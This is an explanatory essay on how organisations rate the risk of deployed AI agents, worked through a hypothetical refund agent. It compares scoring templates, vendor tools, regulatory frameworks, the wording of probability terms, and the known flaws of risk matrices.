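# How AI agent risk is rated, why the ratings are hard to compare, and what a shared standard would need

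## What a risk rating for an AI agent is and how organisations produce one

A risk rating for an AI agent is a number or a label, usually low, medium or high, that expresses how much harm the agent may cause. Organisations use it to decide who has to approve an agent before it goes live, how closely staff watch it afterwards, and sometimes whether it runs at all. They usually produce the rating in-house, using a reviewer's judgement or their own scoring sheet. Because there is no agreed method, one company's "medium" is of little use to another.

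An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. A chatbot that only writes replies is not an agent under this definition, but it becomes one if it is connected to a payment system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a finer test from earlier work by Bommarito and colleagues. Under this test, software has minimal agency if it has a goal, receives information from its surroundings and can act on them. It is a full agentic system if it also works in repeated cycles, adjusts to feedback and has a defined stopping point.

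A hypothetical refund agent answers customers' messages, looks up their purchases and issues refunds of up to $200 without approval. Two companies could run the same software with different data, limits and staff, so a rater has to assess a deployment, meaning one agent in one setting, with its tools, permissions, users, data and safeguards.

### What "risk" means

The usual idea of risk is older than AI agents. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, proposed in the journal *Risk Analysis* that a statement of risk answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad is it if it does happen? Usually more than one thing can happen, so the full answer is a list. In their notation it is a set of triplets, {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. For a refund agent that handles 50,000 cases a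 year, part of the list might look like this, with made-up figures:

| What can happen | How likely | How bad |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds a customer who had no right to the money | 100 times a year (1 case in 500) | $80 each time |
| The agent shows one customer another customer's address | Once a year | $5,000 |
| Customers share a form of words that reliably extracts $200, and 2,000 people use it before staff notice | Once in ten years | $400,000 |

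The everyday errors cost about $8,000 a year. The shared trick costs nothing in most years but averages $40,000 a year over a decade. Two raters could agree on every line of the table and still rate this agent differently. A rater thinking of the everyday errors will probably call it low risk, while one thinking of the shared trick may well call it high risk.

Likelihood is how often a harmful event occurs, or how probable it is, over a stated period or number of uses. Severity is how bad the event is if it occurs. The number of events per year also depends on exposure, meaning how much people use the agent. An error that occurs in one case out of 500 happens 100 times a year if the agent handles 50,000 cases a year, and once a year if it handles 500.

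*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, defines risk in much the same way, as a combination of the likelihood and severity of a harm, and adds that risk depends on context and controls. Any deployment can therefore have two ratings, one for inherent risk, which ignores safeguards, and one for residual risk, which accounts for them. The refund agent's $200 limit is a safeguard, so a rating of "medium" with no further explanation could be for the agent with the limit or without it.

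### Scales, matrices and CVSS

Writing out the list takes work and data, so organisations commonly sort likelihood and severity into categories instead, such as low, medium and high, or 1 to 5. These are ordinal scales, which give the order of the values but not the distance between them. A 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. People commonly add and average these values on scoring sheets, but the results have no clear meaning.

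A risk matrix combines the two scales in a grid, with likelihood down the side, severity along the top and a risk label in every cell. A risk rated "possible" and "critical" might be labelled "high". The US Department of Defense set out one version in 1984, and the matrix has since spread to aviation, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity and other fields. It appeals to teams largely because they can fill it in without any data. One of its well-known faults is that risks of very different sizes can get the same label.

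In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, with bands such as 7.0 to 8.9 for "high". Ghosh and colleagues consider it well suited to ordinary security vulnerabilities but insufficient for agents, because a weakness in one component, such as untrusted data entering through a tool, can lead to system-level harm to a user. CVSS also doesn't cover losses that involve no software flaw, such as when the refund agent pays a customer who lies.

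### From a filled-in form to a label

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes the typical procedure in industry. A team identifies a system's risks and scores each one for likelihood and for impact, often on a matrix. The team usually has some broad guidance on what might raise or lower a score, but the scores otherwise depend on intuition and on what the reviewer knows about the case.

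The *AI Risk Assessment Template* from the FSI Agent Governance Framework (version 1.2, January 2026) is a good example of a risk rating form, and has US financial rules built into it. The reviewer first enters the agent's name, purpose, users, data and outputs, and proposes a "zone", from zone 1 for low-risk agents to zone 3 for high-risk ones. The reviewer then assesses five categories of risk: data, regulatory, operational, security and reputational. For each category, they answer a few yes-or-no questions or rate factors such as data volume, attack surface and public visibility as low, medium or high, then give the whole category a rating of low, medium or high.

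The arithmetic comes next. Low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. Data and regulatory risk each carry a weight of 25%, operational and security risk 20% each, and reputational risk 10%. A weighted total of 1.0 to 1.5 is low, 1.6 to 2.2 is medium and 2.3 to 3.0 is high. (The weights can also produce 1.55, for which there is no band.)

The refund agent has access to customers' personal and payment details, so its data risk is 3 under the template's printed criteria. Its regulatory risk is also 3, if one matching phrase is enough, because "customer-facing" appears in the high row. Together, those two categories contribute 1.5 points to the overall score. The template has no printed criteria for the other three categories, so two reviewers can follow it and still reach different ratings. A reviewer who picks low for operational and security risk and medium for reputational risk gets 2.1,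 which is medium. A reviewer who picks medium for all three gets 2.5, which is high.

The zone determines whose signatures a team needs to launch its agent. A zone 2 agent needs signatures from a manager and the AI governance lead. A customer-facing agent in zone 3 needs five signatures, from the business owner, the AI governance lead, the compliance officer, the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

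Some of the factors, such as attack surface, clearly affect likelihood, but the reviewer never estimates how often something will go wrong. The closest entry is "hallucination risk", which is also rated low, medium or high. The reviewer includes the number of users in the description, and it helps determine whether a small agent qualifies for a one-page checklist, but it doesn't affect the score. After the label is set, the reviewer writes down the initial risk, the controls and the residual risk, with no rule for how much a control reduces the risk, and then ticks yes or no for whether the residual risk is acceptable.

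Software can also produce the label. Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations* describes how one of the security company's products rates the agents on a customer's systems. The product looks for a set of risk types. The company has given each type a severity in advance, worth 100 points for critical, 50 for high, 25 for medium and 10 for low. The product adds up the points for everything it detects and rates the agent low at 0 to 24 points, medium at 25 to 74, high at 75 to 149, and critical at 150 or more. One high finding and two low ones total 70 points, so the agent is rated medium. Three medium findings total 75, so the agent is rated high, the same rating it would get for a single critical finding.

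This has the advantage of removing the reviewer's discretion, so two customers with the same findings get the same label. But the points measure only potential impact. The sum leaves out likelihood and how much the agent is used, so a refund agent that handles 500 cases a year gets the same score as one that handles 50,000. An agent with no findings scores 0 and is rated "low", even if it has a fault that isn't on the product's list. Palo Alto Networks recommends using the labels to compare agents and decide which to deal with first, and the number of cases seems to matter a good deal for that purpose.

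Other methods would decide the refund agent's label differently. The twelve-factor rubric of Liu and colleagues rates an agent high if any one factor is high, and one factor is high for any agent whose failures could reach the public. Under this rubric, there is no need to choose between 2.1 and 2.5.

### The pressure to rate low

The people who fill in such forms often want the agent to go live, and this is central to Murphy and Matthews' criticism of current practice. A higher rating may delay deployment or require the team to pay for more controls, so the team has a reason to describe the risk as manageable. Murphy and Matthews add that people overestimate their chances of a good outcome, give too much weight to incidents they remember, and stay close to the first number they heard. The template above makes that last bias more likely, since the reviewer enters the proposed zone before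 rating anything.

Their evidence for this is indirect. It comes from general research on judgement and studies of accidents in other industries, and they do not measure how far AI teams underrate their own systems. They also cite failures such as the home-pricing algorithm that led to $304 million in losses at Zillow and the trading software that cost Knight Capital $440 million in an hour, but they do not show that anyone had given either system a low rating beforehand. Still, the incentive to underrate is plausible, because five signatures are harder to get than two.

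What Murphy and Matthews propose is to stop asking reviewers how likely a failure is and to ask them things they can check. They break likelihood and impact down into 64 observable factors, grouped under seven categories of risk. For bias, a reviewer would look at whether anyone has tested for it, whether the application is a new one, how diverse the affected population is and what the record of past incidents looks like. A rule of thumb turns the answers into a rating. Each risk starts at 1, very low, and goes up a step for every factor that is relevant. In their example, a system with many users and with data that is both very sensitive and very valuable has three relevant impact factors for the risk of exposing data, so its impact is at least 4 out of 5. The score for the risk may then be

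likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5),

with each of the three rated from 1 to 5.

For the refund agent, an impact of 4, a likelihood of 2 and controls of 3 would give a score of 4 × 2 × 0.4 = 3.2. If the team rates its controls at 5, the score is zero however high the impact and likelihood, which is an odd weakness in a scheme meant to resist optimism.

The checkable questions seem better than the vague one, if only because a second person can review the evidence. But someone still has to decide which factors are relevant and whether 10,000 users is "many", and Murphy and Matthews accept that some judgement will always remain. They present no trial of the framework and say it still needs empirical validation in a range of organisations. So it is unknown whether two reviewers with the 64 factors would agree more often than two without them, or whether the scores would track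 actual incidents. The paper also relies on a US executive order that requires AI to be free of ideological bias, but that order concerns model outputs, and the case for better risk ratings does not depend on it.

There is little documentation of how many organisations rate their agents or what methods they use. Sharma (2026), in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, writes that most enterprises can say how many people have access to their financial systems, but few can say how many agents do, and few systematically measure the exposure. Sharma, a managing partner at the consultancy EY, bases these claims on work with clients, not on a survey, and EY sells advice on such problems.

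### What the official frameworks leave open

The best-known official documents describe processes for managing AI risk but don't provide a shared scale for rating it. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. Two companies can follow either document faithfully, one using a three-point scale and the other its own formula, and produce ratings that nobody can compare.

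The EU AI Act has four tiers, with binding obligations for high-risk systems. These tiers are legal categories, and a system's tier depends mainly on its use. Systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness are on the Act's high-risk list, but systems that handle customer refunds are not. If the company raised the refund agent's limit from $200 to $20,000, the possible losses would be much larger, but the legal tier would stay the same.

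US regulators' current guidance on the risk of banks' models does not cover AI agents. In April 2026 three agencies replaced guidance dating from 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. In a footnote, the agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and place them outside the guidance, adding that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything not covered. According to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, the guidance leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

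SR 26-2 would not make ratings comparable even for the statistical models it covers. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies describe what contributes to model risk, including exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio a model affects. But they set no common scale, note that similar models may pose different risks at different banks, and attach no penalty to ignoring the guidance.

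The OCC's *Super Intelligence*, published in November 2026, is a framework for bank examiners that deals specifically with agents. "Super intelligence" is its term for what US law has called artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests that a bank may classify an agent by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. This approach is sensible and fits the refund agent well. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a longer list of possible factors, including reversibility, customer and financial impact, and the scope of the agent's permissions.

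The framework also contains a method for sorting agents into tiers, which the OCC calls illustrative. The method sets no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess their own systems with it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026), so each bank can keep using its own form.

### Decisions that need comparable ratings

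Ranking agents within one firm is the least demanding use of a risk rating. A company with 40 agents and enough staff to review ten of them properly needs only the right order. A single method can provide that even if its labels mean nothing outside the company, but reviewers have to apply it consistently. If one reviewer would give the refund agent 2.1 and another would give it 2.5, its place in the queue depends on which of them scores it.

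Ratings are harder to use when buying an agent, because they come from different sellers. One vendor might rate its refund agent "low" while a rival rates a similar product "medium". The first may have counted safeguards that the buyer will not have, such as a team checking every tenth refund, while the second counted none. The buyer could easily choose the riskier product because it has the lower rating.

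To price cover from a risk rating, an insurer needs to know how often losses are likely to occur and how much they would cost. An ordinal label such as "high" contains neither figure. Insurers increasingly need this information. US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in cover, according to a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re cited in American Banker. The base was presumably small, since ChatGPT came out in 2022, but insurers that want to fill those gaps will have to compare the risks of different companies' agents.

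Supervisors have to make the same comparison across whole industries. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that US regulators had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state bank regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. An examiner who visits three banks may find three refund agents, all rated medium. One bank may have rated the AI model alone, another the model with its payment tool, and the third the whole service, including the staff who handle refunds above $200.

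## Deciding what is being rated

The examiner cannot compare the three banks' ratings because each bank rated something different. Raters could also choose to rate things other than those three, and the choice can change the label.

The refund agent needs a fuller specification before anyone can rate it. The orders it looks up contain personal data, and it passes refunds over $200 to a member of staff. It keeps no memory after a session ends, and it logs every step. The company has grown, so the agent now handles 120,000 cases a year instead of 50,000.

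### What a rating can be about

The agent runs on a model, which may already have a rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the company's GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A refund agent built on Astra would not have those tools. The model's rating would matter if somebody added them later, but it is not a rating of the agent. An agent built on a much weaker model could easily lose more money if its payment tool had no limit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, seems to have run into the same problem with RiskRubric, its rating system for models. It is extending RiskRubric to agents and the servers that connect them to tools (Catteddu, *RiskRubric Updates*, 2026).

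OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, has drafted a method called AIVSS for scoring individual flaws in agents. According to the security vendor Spektion, the rater starts from the flaw's CVSS score and then scores ten factors that can make the flaw worse in an agent. Each organisation scores these factors itself. If the refund agent's payment tool fails to check that an order belongs to the person asking, AIVSS can rate how serious that is. But like CVSS, it can't score a risk without a published flaw to start from.

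Other raters look at one action at a time. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) rates each action in its context. In its sample scale, an action that scores under 30 out of 100 is low risk and goes ahead automatically, while one that scores 60 or more goes to a person. A $20 refund to a long-standing customer might be low risk and a $200 refund to an account opened that morning high risk, even though the same agent pays both.

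Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, rated kinds of task instead. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from IMDA, the country's digital and media regulator, describes the case. The tasks of Dayos's IT support agent fall into three tiers: the agent handles password resets alone, needs an engineer's approval to correct the links between systems, and may not touch security settings.

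Buyers often want to compare products. The security company Adversa AI scores agents in their documented default settings (*AIRQ Introduction*). It lists optional safeguards in an agent's profile but gives no credit for them, because the score is meant to reflect "what you inherit out of the box" (*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*). This is fair to buyers, but a $200 limit set up by the company using the agent would not count. The score also depends on what vendors publish, which is often very little. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 widely used agents, has no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related fields, and only four of the agents have agent-specific safety evaluations.

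*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues for rating the deployment, because that is where operational risk arises and where someone can address it. The paper calls an agent in a test environment with read-only access a "different risk object" from the same product with access to live systems. It proposes identifying a deployment by recording at least the model and its version, the surrounding software and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and the time when these were all in force.

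This seems the right choice for most decisions about the refund agent. Rating a type of agent is a poor substitute. In their sample ratings, Liu and colleagues rate autonomous agents, including customer service agents that resolve tickets alone, as high risk and transaction agents as medium risk. The refund agent fits both types, so it could be rated either way. The medium rating also looks doubtful because it gives transaction agents the lowest score for authority to act. The rubric reserves that score for read-only or advisory systems, but transaction agents execute payments. Liu and colleagues call the scores illustrative and tell users to rate specific systems.

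Connected agents are harder to rate. Liu and colleagues give the whole group the highest tier of any member. But Hsu and colleagues point out that a group can do things that none of its members can do alone. For example, one agent can retrieve data, another can prepare a transaction and a third can submit it. Under the highest-tier rule, three agents rated low would make a group rated low, even if together they can move money. Agents can also work against each other. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks the larger refunds. A reviewer who tested each agent separately would not see that some customers are offered refunds they never receive.

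Many banks now build agents on shared platforms, and Hsu and colleagues would give each platform its own profile. Otherwise, a faulty permission template could affect every agent on the platform without appearing in any agent's profile.

The last possibility is to rate a change. If the company wants to raise the refund limit to $500, it needs to know how much risk the change would add. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) assesses such changes before anyone makes them, using the agent's existing logs. The logs are a fair guide only if everything else stays the same. If a supplier updates the model without changing its name, the logs still describe the previous version.

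### Three reviewers, three labels

Suppose the company asks three people to rate the refund agent. A finance manager considers a single refund and rates the agent low, because the refund can be at most $200 and the log shows who received it. The head of customer service considers the deployment over a year and rates it medium. If one case in 500 ends in a wrongful refund of $80, the company loses $19,200 a year over 240 errors, and the agent may also show someone another customer's address. A security analyst considers the product as the vendor ships it and rates it high, because it has no refund limit until the buyer sets one and its memory lasts between sessions.

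All three raters are honest, and they may all be right. They have to agree on what they are rating before they can agree on what "medium" means.

### How Singapore's framework finds the risks

Once a rater has settled on a deployment, the next job is to find out what can go wrong with it. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has a method for this called the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. (It is also known as ARC, like the unrelated framework of Liu and colleagues.) Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, trace risks to three sources:

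- the components of an agent, which are its model, instructions, tools and memory
- the design of the system, including how agents connect, who has access to what, and how staff monitor it
- its capabilities, meaning what it can do on its own, such as run code, search the internet or make payments.

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, as described on its website, separates risks that apply to every agent from those that come with a particular capability. The rater looks up both kinds in a numbered register, where each entry links one part of the system to a way of failing and a resulting harm. The register uses three ways of failing: the agent gets something wrong, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or other resource breaks or is inadequate.

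The refund agent has the capability that Khoo and colleagues call "Business Transactions". One risk of this capability is that the agent carries out a transaction beyond its authority, for example by paying $500 without asking. A wrongful refund of $80 is within its authority and so doesn't fall under that risk. The rater would probably have to use the entry for unreliable models instead. The agent's session-only memory reduces the risk that one customer's data appears in another's conversation, and its logs reduce the risk that nobody can reconstruct a failure.

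It is debatable whether the "Official Communication" capability applies. It covers messages that formally represent the organisation and go out without human oversight. A reply that promises a refund might qualify, and if it does, the list of risks also includes inaccurate promises.

The rater then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood and sets aside those below the organisation's own thresholds. For a hypothetical research agent, the thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and 10 of the 38 applicable risks remain. For a hypothetical coding agent, 25 of 48 remain, but that company is more cautious and uses a likelihood threshold of 3. A risk that scores 3 on both scales would therefore need controls at the second company but not the first, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

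The method makes it easy to see where each risk comes from, an advantage over a form with five broad categories. However, it produces a list of risks and controls without an overall label, and Khoo and colleagues have not yet tested it empirically.

### Before or after safeguards

An inherent risk rating is supposed to leave out safeguards, but it is hard to say what the refund agent would be without them. If the rater removes the $200 limit, the agent can pay any amount. If the rater also removes the restrictions on the agent's credentials, it may be able to reach the rest of the payment system. A rater who keeps removing safeguards will eventually be assessing an agent that nobody would run.

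Scoring sheets also tend to count some safeguards without labelling them as safeguards. Liu and colleagues' rubric gives an agent the lowest autonomy score if a person has to approve every action. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a score based partly on the tools registered to an agent, regardless of how often the agent uses them. Human oversight is also an input, so the score doesn't measure inherent risk alone. A rater who lowers such a score for human approval counts the same safeguard twice.

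Ratings of residual risk have a different problem, because a safeguard may not work. Khoo and colleagues note that a filter trained on past attacks may miss new ones. Failures of human approval can be harder to notice. Hsu and colleagues would check the approval log to see how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers accept nearly everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would place the agent in a more autonomous tier, whatever its settings require. A yes-or-no form would miss this. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* consists of seven questions about safeguards, including whether the agent uses human oversight, and a company whose staff approve every large refund in two seconds could truthfully answer yes.

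The rater should therefore list every safeguard included in the rating and give the evidence that each one works, rather than reporting only "Residual risk: medium".

### Whose harm, what cause and what period

The $19,200 in the example is the company's loss. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses the money and the company keeps it. If a rating counted only direct losses to the company, the agent could improve its rating by refusing every refund.

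Raters also differ on which causes of harm they count. Adversa AI measures how easily an attacker can compromise an agent and how much damage would follow. Hsu and colleagues leave out whether cybersecurity is adequate and concentrate on whether the agent operates reliably within its limits. An agent could do well on one rating and badly on the other, and both could be correct. Google's category of "rogue actions" includes both accidents and attacks. The rater of a refund agent should also say how dishonest customers are classified, since a person can lie about a missing parcel without hacking anything.

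The period can change a rating completely. An event with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per case sounds very rare. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one such event in 120,000 cases is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^120,000 ≈ 70%.

One reviewer could correctly call a risk "very unlikely" in a single case while another correctly calls the same risk "likely" over a year.

A rating also needs an expiry date. Hsu and colleagues give each profile a validity period and a list of changes that cancel it early, such as a new type of action with more serious consequences or the removal of a critical control.

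### Why a list of actions is better than a description

The description "The agent helps customers and pays refunds of up to $200" is accurate but doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each payment, order or customer. If it applies to each payment, someone with a $1,000 order might collect $200 five times. A list of the agent's tools, with the permissions and limits for each, would make this clear.

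Kovrr's *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026) argues that a method that starts from a description of the agent "has produced an estimate of the sentence rather than the agent". Agents gain access as their tasks grow, but the description usually isn't updated. Kovrr recommends listing what an agent can access from its permissions, not from a workshop with the engineers. The company sells software that compiles such lists, but the argument is sound. A list can expose the kind of error Hsu and colleagues describe, in which the policy allows an agent only to read data but its credentials also allow it to write.

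There is some evidence that lists help reviewers. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) recorded the tools, permissions, memory, approval steps and logs of 13 open-source agents in a fixed format. They then checked, across 14 categories of risk, whether the records contained enough information for a reviewer to notice each risk that applied. The records were sufficient for 100% of these risks, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary inventory of software components. Dutta and Moharir designed the format with such risks in mind, which weakens this result. Their test of whether software could detect changes is more useful. They made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified the type of every one. The software can detect only changes that appear in the records, so a company still has to keep its list up to date.

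Lists work less well for general-purpose agents, because an entry such as "can use a web browser" excludes almost nothing. Even the refund agent, which has only a few tools, can "send a reply", and in that reply it could promise a customer anything. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), assessors have to sign off on systems whose possible activities nobody can list in advance, and the usual response is to restrict the agent until a conventional assessment can cover it.

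### A record of what was rated

The refund agent's record could fit on one page. Most of the fields below follow Hsu and colleagues, and the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | One deployment: the refund agent in live customer service, including the staff who handle larger refunds |
| Version | Exact model version, instructions and settings in force on 1 December 2026 |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
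| Permitted actions | Read messages; send replies; look up orders; pay refunds of up to $200 per order; pass a case to staff |
| Blocked actions | Pay more than $200 per order; change orders; keep memory between sessions; call other agents |
| Source of these lists | Tool settings and payment credentials, checked on 1 December 2026 |
| Data | Order records with personal data |
| Use and period | 120,000 cases a year; the rating covers 12 months |
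| Inherent or residual | Residual |
| Safeguards counted | Refund limit, tested in the payment system; staff review of larger refunds, checked against the approval log |
| Harm counted | Losses to the company and to customers, including refunds wrongly refused |
| Causes counted | Agent errors, dishonest customers, attacks and tool failures |
| Rating ends early if | The model, instructions, tools, credentials, refund limit or memory change, or the agent gains access to another agent |

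## Giving low, medium and high a fixed meaning

The record specifies what the company is rating, but the rater still has to choose "low", "medium" or "high". If one reader takes "low" to mean a 1% chance of a serious loss in a year and another takes it to mean 20%, most of the work that went into the record is wasted.

### How people read "likely" and "unlikely"

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts told officials in Washington that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts in charge, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant,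 and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent's remedy was a table that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" 75% give or take 12, "probably not" 30% give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" 7% give or take 5. No phrase covered a 15% chance. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, disliked the idea because they thought numbers implied a precision that analysts don't have.

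A handful of colleagues is a small sample, but a later test with 23 NATO officers gave a similar result. The officers read sentences that were identical except for the phrase expressing probability, and assigned a percentage to each. They largely agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely on most of the other phrases.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a table defining the probability terms in its reports. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested whether readers understand the words that way. They gave 223 people 13 sentences from a panel report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some people saw only the words, some could also consult the panel's table, and others saw a numerical range in the sentence itself.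 People tended to read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they had the table. Those who saw the range in the sentence came closer to the panel's meaning and distinguished better between the terms.

Budescu and colleagues then compared the table with the printed ranges in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people across 24 countries and 17 languages. The pattern was much the same everywhere. A company that defines "medium" in a policy document but prints only the word on its rating form is therefore giving its reviewers the version that worked less well.

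Printed numbers reduce the problem but don't remove it. In 2004 Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry asked 120 patients on statins how likely they were to get certain side effects. European guidance uses "common" for side effects that affect 1% to 10% of patients and "rare" for those that affect 0.01% to 0.1%. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put their chance at 34% on average, compared with 8% for patients who read a number. For pancreatitis, a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18% and 2%, so even patients who read a number overestimated that risk by a factor of about 20 or more on average.

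People also read the same likelihood phrase as a higher probability when it describes a worse event, as Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in three studies published in 2011. A reviewer who reads that a privacy breach is "unlikely" may therefore assume a higher probability than one who reads that a late reply is "unlikely". This complicates any method that asks for likelihood and severity separately and then combines them.

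### How bad is "critical"?

Words for severity have a different problem. Their meaning depends on who bears the loss. The US Department of Defense's 2012 safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, attaches dollar amounts to the words. A loss of $10 million or more is catastrophic, $1 million to $10 million is critical, $100,000 to $1 million is marginal, and anything less is negligible. On this scale, the shared trick that costs the refund agent's owner $400,000 is marginal, even though the same loss might put a small retailer out of business.

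A word's rank also varies between scales. "Critical" is second to "catastrophic" in the Department of Defense's scale but is the top label in Palo Alto Networks' product.

Measuring harm in money also leaves out a lot. When the refund agent shows one customer another customer's address, the harm is usually small, but it could be very serious if the second customer is hiding from a violent former partner. The Department of Defense handles this by listing several kinds of harm under each severity level, so a death and a loss of $10 million both count as catastrophic. Treating those harms as equally severe is a value judgement. Two companies could reasonably make it differently, and their ratings would then differ even if they agreed on every fact.

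### What a matrix does to the numbers

Suppose the company defines low, medium and high likelihood with cutoffs at 10% and 50% a year, and low, medium and high loss with cutoffs at $10,000 and $100,000. It labels the nine cells in the usual way. Each cell below also shows the range of expected loss it can contain, which is the average loss over a period, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

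| Chance in a year | Loss under $10,000 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000 | Loss over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium (up to $10,000) | High ($5,000 to $100,000) | High (over $50,000) |
| 10% to 50% | Low (up to $5,000) | Medium ($1,000 to $50,000) | High (over $10,000) |
| Under 10% | Low (up to $1,000) | Low (up to $10,000) | Medium (any amount) |

An 11% chance of losing $11,000 is rated medium, and its expected loss is $1,210. A 9% chance of losing $900,000 is also rated medium, but its expected loss is $81,000, about 67 times as much. A 51% chance of losing $11,000 is rated high, although its expected loss is only $5,610. A manager who dealt with the high risk first would leave the largest expected loss until later.

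Tony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such errors result from the method itself. He found that the bands in a typical matrix are so coarse that it can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. The other pairs either share a label or have labels that don't show which risk is larger.

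Cox also proposed a minimum standard, weak consistency, which requires every risk in a "high" cell to be larger than every risk in a "low" cell. The company's matrix fails this standard because it rates a 9% chance of losing $90,000 as low, even though the expected loss of $8,100 is more than the $5,610 of the high risk above. The company could fix this by changing the cell for likely, mid-sized losses from high to medium. But that would widen "medium", which already includes everything from almost nothing to an unlimited amount.

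Under weak consistency, a matrix can't label any cell in the lowest likelihood band "high", because that band includes events with almost no chance of happening. An 8% chance of losing $50 million would be rated medium at most. This seems a serious drawback for AI agents if the main worry is a rare event that does enormous damage.

A matrix can also do worse than chance when the more frequent risks are the less severe ones, as they often are. One of Cox's examples has two bands on each scale. To put it in money terms, suppose losses run up to $1 million, and the bands split at a likelihood of 50% and a loss of $500,000. A risk is low if it is in the lower band on both scales and medium if it is in the upper band on one. Suppose also that the probability plus the loss in millions of dollars always equals 0.75, so larger losses are less likely. A 70% chance of losing $50,000 is then medium,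 with an expected loss of $35,000, while a 40% chance of losing $350,000 is low, with an expected loss of $140,000. Every medium risk has an expected loss below $125,000, and every low risk has one above it. Someone using the labels to choose the larger of a medium risk and a low one would therefore always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

The refund agent's risks roughly fit this pattern. Wrongful refunds rate high in the company's nine-cell matrix because they are almost certain to happen and cost $19,200 a year in total. The shared trick happens about once in ten years (about a 9.5% chance in any one year) and costs $400,000. It rates medium, even though its average cost is higher, at $40,000 a year. If the rater entered the $80 loss from a single wrongful refund instead of the yearly total, wrongful refunds would rate medium too.

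In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), a paper on the oil and gas industry, Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel showed that the ranking depends on arbitrary design choices, such as where the bands begin and end. If the company moved its first loss boundary from $10,000 to $12,000, the 51% chance of losing $11,000 would drop from high to medium, and the 11% chance from medium to low.

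A shared standard would also need to say whether 1 is the best or worst score, because the choice can change how risks rank when organisations number their bands and multiply likelihood by severity. Suppose one risk is frequent but minor, and another is in the middle band on both scales. If 3 is the worst score, the frequent risk gets 3 × 1 = 3 and the middling one gets 2 × 2 = 4, so the middling risk ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst score, the frequent risk gets 1 × 3 = 3 and the middling one still gets 4, but a lower product is now worse, so the frequent risk ranks as worse.

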